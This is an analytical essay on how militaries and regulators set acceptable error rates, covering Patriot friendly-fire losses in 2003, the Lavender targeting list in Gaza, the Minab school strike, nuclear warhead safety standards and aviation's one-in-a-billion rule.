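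When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The Army left the war confident in automatic mode. It had in effect adopted a tolerance for error meant for nuclear war, without deciding whether that tolerance suited crowded airspace.

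In 2003 Patriot's main job was again to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles hurt anyone or caused any damage. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

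### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

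The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which found that the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed their rules of engagement.

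Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have checked an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

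On paper, the Tornado had at least three independent barriers of the kind that count under the Pentagon's software guidance: the encrypted code, the unencrypted code and a headquarters that could recognise a returning aircraft. But the inquiry thought the missing communications equipment might also explain the missing codes, so one late shipment may have removed two of the three barriers.

### The American F/A-18

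After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

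Because of the precaution, an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Improvising a safeguard during a war is risky because nobody has had time to test how it interacts with the rest of the system.

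Between these two incidents, on 25 March, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the aircraft, FlightGlobal (2004) reported. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

### Millions of chances to make a rare mistake

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of major combat, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were on the ground. The Defense Science Board reasoned that these units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that "even very-low-probability failures could result in regrettable fratricide incidents", meaning the killing of one's own side.

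Patriot's safety record therefore depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|
| Target attacked | 2 in 11, or 18% |
| Coalition flight | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sighting of a flight by a Patriot unit | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row assumes that each of the 60 units had one chance to see each flight. The true number of sightings is unknown, because many aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several times. But on that assumption, a system that killed three airmen in two weeks would fall into the Pentagon's "improbable" category, for mishaps rarer than one in a million. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory used the first row and called the 18% rate "unacceptable". CBS's *60 Minutes* counted three friendly targets in 12 uses, apparently with the F-16 as one of the three.

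A commander could have been right to keep Patriot on despite an 18% error rate, because the nine Iraqi missiles might have killed many more than three people, especially if they had carried the chemical warheads the coalition feared. The stronger criticism is that the Army could have had nearly all of this protection with fewer mistakes. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would have spared the Tornado without making it harder to stop a ballistic missile.

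### Who had known, and what changed

The losses did not surprise people who worked on air defence. The Defense Science Board said IFF had already performed badly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the support to fix it. Philip Coyle, a former director of the Pentagon's testing office, said joint tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems in telling friend from foe. "This clearly was not a priority," he said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

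Crews had also reported near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. After 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) reports that Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery in 2003, saw the system show operators incoming missiles where there were US aircraft or nothing at all.

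The Army owned Patriot, but the aircraft at risk belonged to other services and to allies, which may partly explain the delay in repairing it. Misidentifying an aircraft in an exercise also kills nobody, so it is easy to put off the repair for another year.

Risk tolerance changed abruptly once people had died. After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the rule largely ended Patriot's role in the war. Luckily, no more missiles came, but if Iraq had fired another at a crowded base, the new rule might have led to more deaths than the old one. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

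The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the IFF system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

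The fixes were incomplete. Hawley found that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved on before they were fully proficient. Tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

The Pentagon had required "positive human control" of such systems for years without clearly defining it. Hawley wrote that in practice this could mean little more than a person sitting at the console, and that a poorly trained crew made Patriot "a de facto fully automated system". The current demand for "appropriate" human judgement could fail in the same way if nobody sets a standard for the people exercising it.

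### How Lavender chose people

On 7 October 2023 an attack led by the Palestinian group Hamas killed around 1,200 people in Israel. According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army then decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, a policy that covered tens of thousands of people. In earlier wars it had reserved such attacks for senior commanders, a few dozen people whom analysts could investigate one by one.

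In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six officers who had used AI to find targets in Gaza. Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces their investigation. Lavender is a model trained on data about known militants. It rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled a known militant. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit lists clues such a system might use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones and addresses.

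Someone had to choose the rating above which a person counted as a militant, so the model did not determine how many people to target. The officers said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak.

### What the 90% figure measured

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army approved general use of the list. From then on, officers had to treat a name on the list almost as an order, without looking at the evidence behind it.

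A sample of that size allows a rough estimate. If staff checked 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate at the time was probably between 7% and 13%. At 10%, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 people whom the army had no reason to attack.

But the figure has several weaknesses. It measured affiliation with Hamas, which also employs police and civil servants. One source said Lavender's training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants, which would make the model more likely to pick civilians. The checkers could only compare the model's results with their own intelligence, which could also be wrong.

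The result also applied only to the rating cut-off in use when the staff drew the sample. A senior officer, B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold." For example, a strict cut-off might give 10,000 names, of which 1,000 are wrong. Lowering it might add 10,000 less certain names, of which 3,000 are wrong. The error rate would then double to 20%, but the army's reported rate would still be 10%.

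### Twenty seconds per person

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was male, because Hamas's military wing has no women. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

This check would catch the error if a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not if he had passed it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

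He nevertheless defended the system, saying that everyone in his unit had lost someone on 7 October and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The argument is serious, because a grieving analyst might well be wrong more than one time in ten. But nobody has published an error rate for the analysts, so Lavender's can't be compared with theirs. The older method was also too slow to produce 37,000 targets, an advantage the comparison leaves out.

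### Civilian deaths allowed per target

Two of the officers said the army also set a limit on how many civilians it could kill in an attack on a junior militant. One said the limit was 15 and the other said 20. B. said it was 15 in the first week, though hardly anyone counted who was in the houses. It then fell to five, which made attacks "really difficult" because soldiers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. "Then they raised the number again," he said. The officers said the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in an attack on a senior commander.

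This limit could matter far more than Lavender's accuracy. With a limit of 15, 100 attacks on supposed junior militants could kill as many as 1,500 bystanders. At a 10% error rate, ten of the targets would not be militants, and up to 150 of the bystanders would die in those ten people's homes. A perfect model would save at most those 160 people. Up to 1,350 other bystanders could still be killed within the rules, without any mistake by the model or the officer.

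These are maximums, since many houses hold fewer people. But the limit works only if the estimate of who is at home is accurate. The officers said that in earlier wars, staff spent a lot of time checking this. In Gaza they relied on automated estimates that were often wrong, and sometimes the target was out when the bomb hit.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied having any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who might be one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said its directives require an analyst to verify each target independently and a commander to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its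 military advantage. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Some of the statement could be true along with the officers' accounts, because it describes what directives require, while the officers described what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that the military does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

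The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the intelligence unit's AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. The tool had been used in 2021, so the lecture doesn't prove how the army used Lavender two years later.

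The officers' accounts also conflict. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, but the others said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks in. If both are right, Lavender can't have selected the targets for most of the earliest strikes on junior militants. The other officers described its heavy use for longer than a week or two, so the officers may remember the timing differently.

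### What outsiders have established

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the evidence suggested the military was more concerned with speed than accuracy. It also cautioned that nobody could fully verify +972 Magazine's reporting without access to the systems.

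No outside body has published a measured error rate for Lavender, and the war's overall casualty figures do not provide one. The Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy cites a United Nations count of at least 64,656 Palestinians killed, including more than 18,000 children. That count does not separate people whom software misidentified from people whom commanders expected to kill, or from people who died in strikes carried out without AI.

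The 90% figure therefore depends on the testimony of anonymous officers, though they had first-hand experience and little obvious reason to invent a number that reflects badly on their own work. It's reasonable to believe that the army used such a list and tolerated a known error rate, but the exact rate is much less certain.

### The US figure for civilian casualties

US forces had their own threshold, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Planners estimated how many civilians a strike would probably kill. The commander in charge could approve the strike if the estimate was below the cut-off, but if it was higher, the request went to someone more senior.

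+972 quotes 2021 remarks by Peter Gersten, a general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. He said the non-combatant casualty value would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command, who ran US operations across the Middle East, for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

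Like the risk levels in the Pentagon's safety standard, the cut-off determined who had to decide whether to strike. It did not prohibit strikes above it, and strikes below it still had to be lawful. A commander couldn't lawfully kill five civilians to destroy a lorry of no military value just because the cut-off was ten. The Israeli officers described a looser practice, in which a number replaced the judgement about each strike. The Israeli military says it makes that judgement every time.

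People can come to treat any such figure as an allowance. The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, which may encourage commanders to think about each case but also removes a clear point at which someone more senior has to review the strike. A cut-off of zero for minor targets is strict and easy to understand, and it would have stopped most of the strikes on junior militants that the Israeli officers described.

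### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had recommended the site.

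The original error seems to have been in the data. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. Erfan (2026) relays these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates AI's role, since it was only one of four causes.

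The Pentagon began its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October, when David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He was outside the chain of command, so this was an informed guess.

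It is therefore unknown whether Maven picked out the school by its own analysis or passed on an old entry from a database. It is also unknown who reviewed the recommendation, for how long, and whether they could see the date of the images. If the software only passed on an old entry, it may have worked as designed. In that case, a limit on the model's error rate would not have saved the children, but a rule against approving targets from images more than a few days old might have.

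The pace of the war made such checks harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that their users may not have been able to keep up. Planners could have prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, so the 86 seconds doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision. But a target file prepared early can be out of date by the time the missile is launched.

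### Limits chosen in advance and limits that emerge under pressure

The 18% share of friendly aircraft among Patriot's targets resulted from separate decisions about software, training and equipment. Nobody in the US Army had approved that rate, and the Army learned it only after the deaths. If someone had set a written limit before the war, such as one friendly aircraft in 100,000 flights, testers would have had a reason to check whether the IFF failures in exercises were consistent with it. Someone would also have had to explain the loss of the Tornado as a breach of the limit. Instead, it was treated as an accident, and commanders improvised a fix.

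If the officers' account is right, the Israeli army measured Lavender's accuracy before relying on it. But the officers did not describe any minimum accuracy set before the test. An army that measures 90% and then decides that 90% is enough might have been satisfied with 85%. The army later lowered the rating cut-off when targets ran short, and raised the limit on civilian deaths after a stricter one had made attacks difficult.

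An army can have good reasons to change its limits during a war. Stopping a rocket crew about to fire on a town justifies more risk than attacking a clerk asleep at home, and no planner can foresee every threat. But a shortage of targets is a poor reason to accept weaker evidence, because the army may just have already attacked the people it had good grounds to attack.

Who can change the limit also matters. One of the officers recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said, adding that nobody at a high level made such decisions. An army could require a general's signature to loosen a limit while letting any officer tighten it. The general might still sign, but would have to give a reason, and investigators would know whom to question.

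Mistakes also lead to change only if someone with the power to respond learns of them. An air force notices when it loses an aircraft, and within two weeks of the Tornado's loss the US Air Force had taken control of Patriot's launches. When a bomb kills a man at home who was wrongly identified as a militant, his family may know about the error, but they can't take away the army's authority to fire.

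## The one-in-a-million standard for nuclear weapon accidents

Since 1968, the Pentagon has required that a newly designed nuclear warhead have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion if it is caught in a plane crash, fire or other accident. The Pentagon set this limit in advance, and civilian laboratories had to design warheads to meet it. It is the closest precedent for a numerical limit on catastrophic failures of AI weapons, although nobody could directly test whether a warhead met it.

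### Comparing bombs with natural disasters

In June 1955, an Army office proposed a way to decide how many accidental nuclear explosions the country could tolerate. Its staff took the major US catastrophes of the previous 50 years and matched each to a nuclear explosion that would have killed as many people or done as much damage. They then worked out how often disasters of each size occurred. The nation had survived these disasters, so they inferred it could survive accidental explosions at the same rate. They proposed roughly that rate as acceptable in wartime and a tenth of it in peacetime.

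The Army study itself appears to be unavailable, according to an article for the Federation of American Scientists. Its reasoning survives in the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), in which military planners turned the national rates into limits for a single weapon. They multiplied the tolerable number of accidents per year by the years a weapon would spend in the stockpile, and divided by the number of weapons. If the country would tolerate one explosion in 1,000 years, for example, and kept 10,000 weapons for ten years each, the limit would be

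0.001 × 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million per weapon.

The planners' actual goal was stricter. They wanted each weapon to have less than a one in 10 million chance of exploding by accident during its time in the stockpile, counting every cause, including human error and sabotage. But if meeting this goal would make a weapon "militarily unusable", they would accept a chance of one in 50,000 for weapons above ten kilotons that were ready for use, and one in 10,000 for smaller ones. By their arithmetic, these looser limits left a 22% chance that at least one ready weapon of one to ten kilotons would explode by accident within ten years.

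The planners knew the comparison with natural disasters was weak. People tend to accept a flood as tragic but unavoidable, they wrote, whereas after a nuclear accident they would probably blame the military and the scientists. An accident might also look like an enemy attack and provoke retaliation. The calculation left out both effects. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, used the same yardstick but warned that he did not necessarily agree with it. Nor does surviving natural disasters show that a country should accept nuclear accidents as well.

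None of this was official policy, since the Project published the paper only to stimulate ideas. But it shows unusually plainly how the planners started from what the nation could survive and then relaxed the limit where the armed forces needed a usable weapon.

A year later, Fred Iklé of RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, studied unauthorised as well as accidental explosions in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958). He proposed locks on the weapons and more use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing in the wrong circumstances. A missile warhead might, for instance, stay disarmed until it detected the acceleration of a launch. Such devices reduce the risk even if nobody knows how large it was to begin with.

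The sensors also offended Air Force officers. When engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical and mechanical parts of nuclear weapons, called them "goofproofers", the officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel (National Security Archive, 2022).

### A number without a unit

By the mid-1960s the Pentagon's requirements for a new warhead typically limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million, without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or on some other basis. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history of weapon safety, security and control, is the fullest account of what happened next. William Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, writes as a participant with strong opinions, but he reproduces many of the original documents.

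Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, saw that if the figure meant one in a million per weapon, the country's roughly 10,000 weapons would create a national risk of about one in 100, which no politician could defend. But Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per accident involving one weapon.

Walske therefore separated accidents from everyday storage and handling, and made the everyday limit 1,000 times stricter. At one in a billion per weapon, 10,000 weapons would carry a combined risk of one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. He sent the new standards to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the laboratories, on 14 March 1968. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes the two main limits in the same terms as the letter that Stevens reproduces. For missile warheads, the limits were:

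| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a premature nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Before launch, in normal storage and operation | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime |
| Before launch, in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire | 1 in a million per warhead exposure or accident |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

The limits cover only component malfunctions in a warhead that has received no signals except specified ones, such as monitoring signals. They exclude human error and sabotage. In 1957 the planners had guessed that human error was about ten times as likely as component failure to set off a weapon. If that guess was even roughly right, a warhead could meet Walske's standard while the real risk was several times higher.

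Stating the limit per accident prevents designers from making a warhead look safer by assuming that pilots rarely crash, but it doesn't limit the number of accidents. If the Air Force flew ten times as many armed bombers and had ten times as many crashes, every warhead would still comply. The laboratories could make each crash less dangerous, but only the military could decide how many bombers to fly. The military stopped keeping armed bombers in the air in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium.

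The standards don't limit the scattering of plutonium either. A group at Sandia looked for an acceptable probability of scattering and found that the resulting restrictions on weapon design would be intolerable.

### The one-point rule

A separate rule covers the conventional explosive around a warhead's nuclear material. A full nuclear explosion requires this explosive to go off at the right places at the same moment, but a bullet or a piece of wreckage is more likely to set it off at one point. The Pentagon sent the rule to the Commission on 3 April 1968. It requires that the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million if the explosive detonates from any one point.

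The new wording, "any one point," required the warhead to meet the limit even if an accident set off the explosive at its weakest spot. Previously, a warhead could meet the limit partly because an accident was unlikely to hit that spot. According to Stevens, a detonation at one particular point had about a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. If the chance of an accident setting off the explosive at exactly that point was also one in 1,000, the two figures multiplied to one in a million. Stevens distrusted such multiplication because an error in either estimate carries through to the result.

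### Why the engineers stopped calculating

Sandia's engineers first tried to calculate the probability of an accidental explosion by listing every way a weapon's circuits could fail. To avoid using secret designs, they tested their computer program on the wiring of an imaginary electric cooker, in a project called HOTPOINT. Even the cooker had far too many possible failure paths to analyse. Meanwhile, contractors were presenting estimates smaller than one in a billion, though nobody had the accident data to support them.

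Tests on real components were more alarming because they showed that fire turned the plastic insulation on circuit boards to char, which conducts electricity. Current could then flow along paths nobody could predict, between circuits that were separate on the wiring diagram.

Stevens decided that the safety case should not depend on probabilities. He wanted to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave in an accident and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. His engineers stopped asking how a whole weapon would behave in a fire and looked instead for a few parts whose behaviour they could predict from well-understood physics. By mid-1969 they had a design.

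Wolfgang explains that a barrier isolates the firing circuit from stray electricity. Power can cross the barrier only through strong links, which are switches tough enough to stay locked in a crash. They unlock only on a signal unlike anything the weapon would meet by chance, so a designer would avoid, say, a common mains voltage.

A hot enough fire will eventually destroy the strong links too. The circuit therefore also contains a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails at a lower temperature, so the weapon stops working before the strong links fail. Wolfgang compares the two to a steel padlock and an ice cream bar, which melts long before the padlock softens.

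As with fuzes, the strict figures come from multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards. Three switches that each fail once in 1,000 times have a combined failure rate of one in a billion, which meets the limit for normal conditions. If an accident destroys one switch, the combined rate for the other two is still one in a million. Engineers can test whether a switch meets the one-in-1,000 rate, but testing it for one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factories would ever make for the weapons.

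Engineers have to judge whether the same accident could defeat both remaining switches. Their judgement concerns only a few simple parts, and other engineers can check it by burning, crushing and electrifying those parts. It doesn't depend on predicting how the rest of the circuit would behave.

### Peurifoy's campaign

Walske's standards applied to new designs, and thousands of older weapons stayed in service. Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and by the end of the year had concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk. He proposed refitting four types with the new safety system.

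Designers can be as reluctant as generals to admit that a product is unsafe. The first people to resist were two vice presidents at his own laboratory, Sandia. They argued that refitting the weapons would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money should go to research.

Peurifoy persuaded his superior, Glenn Fowler, to send a written warning to the general who ran the Commission's weapons programme. In his letter of 15 November 1974, Fowler recommended refitting or retiring seven types of weapon and replacing four more. Until then, he said, the military should keep them on aircraft at high alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

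Stevens described the response as "mostly delaying actions". Officials asked for a detailed safety study of each weapon. When Sandia showed them circuit boards from burned and crushed weapons, two senior officials, one from the Pentagon and one from the civilian agency, were furious. By 1990 Sandia's staff had given the briefing to about 5,000 people.

The military had reasons for waiting. In 1979 the Pentagon endorsed the goal of a safer stockpile but preferred to replace old weapons, and would consider refits only if they did not interfere with producing new ones. It accepted two of the proposed refits, asked for more studies of ten weapon systems and excluded 17. Withdrawing bombs on alert also carried a risk, because they were there to deter an attack. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* argues from the opposite political direction that other federal safety spending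 bought far more safety per dollar than such upgrades.

That argument depends on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion being tiny, which is the point in dispute. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none with a nuclear explosion. But even if each accident had carried a one-in-1,000 risk of one, 1,000 times Walske's limit, the chance of no nuclear explosion in all 32 would still have been 97%. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* lists the shortage of data among the difficulties of assessing an event that has never happened.

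In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs of about four megatons each. One of them went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. According to Sandia reports published by the National Security Archive, a single switch in the "safe" position prevented a nuclear explosion.

By 1988 the dispute centred on the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile carried by B-52 bombers. Peurifoy asked for a meeting with the senior officials responsible for nuclear weapons and got no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, then signed a letter of concern, which also got no reply. He had softened the wording and sent it to a less senior official than his staff had suggested, because he wanted to stay on good terms with his superiors.

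The breakthrough came partly by luck, when Senator John Glenn visited New Mexico in April 1989 to help a colleague's election campaign and heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn asked whether the new energy secretary knew about the problem and offered to raise it with him. The energy secretary and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, soon received briefings. The laboratories' directors testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* reported the story. In 1990, about 16 years after Fowler's letter, Cheney permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

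### The Drell panel

In December 1990 three physicists led by Sidney Drell told the House Armed Services Committee that improving safety should be the top priority of the US nuclear weapons programme. They were troubled that officials had left known problems unaddressed for so long. According to the committee's press release, which Stevens reproduces, better computer models had also shown that for some warheads "unintended nuclear detonations present a greater risk than previously estimated".

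The panel recommended the strong-link and weak-link system, explosives that are harder to set off by accident, and fire-resistant containers for the plutonium. The warheads had not changed, but the panel's finding about the models showed that officials had underestimated their risk despite having a numerical limit.

### Who could overrule whom

The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, shared responsibility for safety. In 1961 President Kennedy gave the Pentagon the primary job of identifying and resolving safety problems with the weapons in its custody, but the commission kept the right to take part. If the two could not agree, the dispute went to the president.

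For each weapon system, a military officer chaired a safety study in which the civilian agency had a vote and could record a dissent. By the mid-1970s the defence secretary needed the agency head's agreement to approve a weapon's safety rules. Stevens and a colleague wrote in 1975 that arguments about responsibilities had sometimes reached the president, but that the two agencies had settled every technical safety question themselves.

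Dissent could be effective. Richard Shay, an official at the Commission, objected that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the shielding around the launch circuits of a Polaris submarine missile and launch the missile without authority. The Navy proposed a fix that Shay thought inadequate. Walske agreed with him, the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes to the fleet, and Shay got a pay rise.

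Shay succeeded because a senior Pentagon official took his side. Peurifoy was criticising weapons already in service, and his opponents included the Pentagon's senior atomic energy official. The laboratories could document a danger and propose a remedy, but they could not take a bomb off an aircraft. The agency above them could have taken the dispute to the president but didn't.

Supporters of the two-agency arrangement also had to defend it. In 1975 the government considered moving the weapons programme into the Pentagon, and the value of having two agencies judge safety was a decisive argument against the move. In 1978 a Pentagon draft would have made the civilian agency subordinate on safety. Sandia protested, and the general in charge of the agency's weapons work rewrote the draft.

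Under *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996), its manual on nuclear weapon safety, the Department of Defense keeps the power to set the numerical criteria, and the Department of Energy designs weapons to meet them. The Department of Defense requires safety improvements only where they are "consistent with cost and operational feasibility". Officials had put off Peurifoy's refits on the same grounds.

Anthropic had a much weaker position than Sandia. It had no vote in a safety study and no route to the president, and it could see little of how the military used its model. Unlike Sandia, however, it could refuse to sell.

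### How far the comparison with AI weapons holds

A nuclear warhead is inactive for almost its whole life, and it is safe as long as it stays inactive. Engineers can therefore lock the firing circuit, make the lock hard to open, and design the weapon to become inoperable if the lock is about to fail. They can do the same for an armed drone in a warehouse, so it would be reasonable to require a very low probability that the drone fires before anyone activates it.

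Like the safeguards on fuzes, such a lock does little to stop an active weapon from attacking a misidentified target. Sandia's engineers could choose a signal that would never occur by accident in nature, but an autonomous weapon relies on a target's appearance, which a civilian vehicle may share and an enemy can imitate.

Weak links have a similar limit. A drone that shuts down when its camera fails is safer for bystanders, but the dangerous case is a fully working drone that has misidentified a vehicle. Shutting down a defensive weapon may also lead to deaths. A laser guarding a base while soldiers sleep may let attacking drones through if it switches off whenever its identification of a target is uncertain.

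Walske's standards permitted a higher chance of premature explosion after launch, one in 10,000 instead of one in a billion, because by then somebody had decided to use the weapon. They did not cover the chance that a warhead would explode as intended but over the wrong place, so they contain nothing comparable to an error rate for choosing targets.

The severity differs too. The one-in-a-million limit was for an accident that might destroy a city, so applying it to every wrongful attack by a drone could rule out weapons that make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The limit is better suited to a shared fault that makes thousands of drones attack the wrong targets at once. The engineers' method could also help contain such a fault. Suppose a commander has 10,000 drones with one missile each. A coded lock, separate from the AI, could keep all but 100 of them disarmed until a person had checked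 what the first 100 hit. If the lock held, a shared fault could cause at most 100 wrongful attacks before someone had a chance to stop it, however badly the model behaved.

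## The one-in-a-billion standard in civil aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner's manufacturer must show that any failure that could destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a civilian agency, sets this threshold, and airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA accepts the evidence. Emil Michael compared Anthropic with Boeing to argue that suppliers should not restrict their customers, but Boeing also has to satisfy this regulator. This system has helped make flying very safe, but under it the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

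### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators developed the method in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's current guidance on aircraft systems, describes their reasoning. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours. They estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, so such hazards should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours.

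That limit covered all system hazards together, and adding up every one of them proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 failure conditions that could each be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share. (A failure condition is something that goes wrong with the aircraft, such as a rudder moving by itself, whichever part caused it.) The sum is

0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion flight hours.

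The figure of 100 was an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each just within its limit, would have about three times the intended total risk. The starting point was also based on how dangerous flying already was, rather than on a judgment about how many deaths the public should accept.

Still, the regulators had a better benchmark than the Army planners who compared nuclear accidents with natural disasters. The regulators based theirs on aircraft accidents and could use later accidents to check whether it worked. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the Concorde figures because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable.

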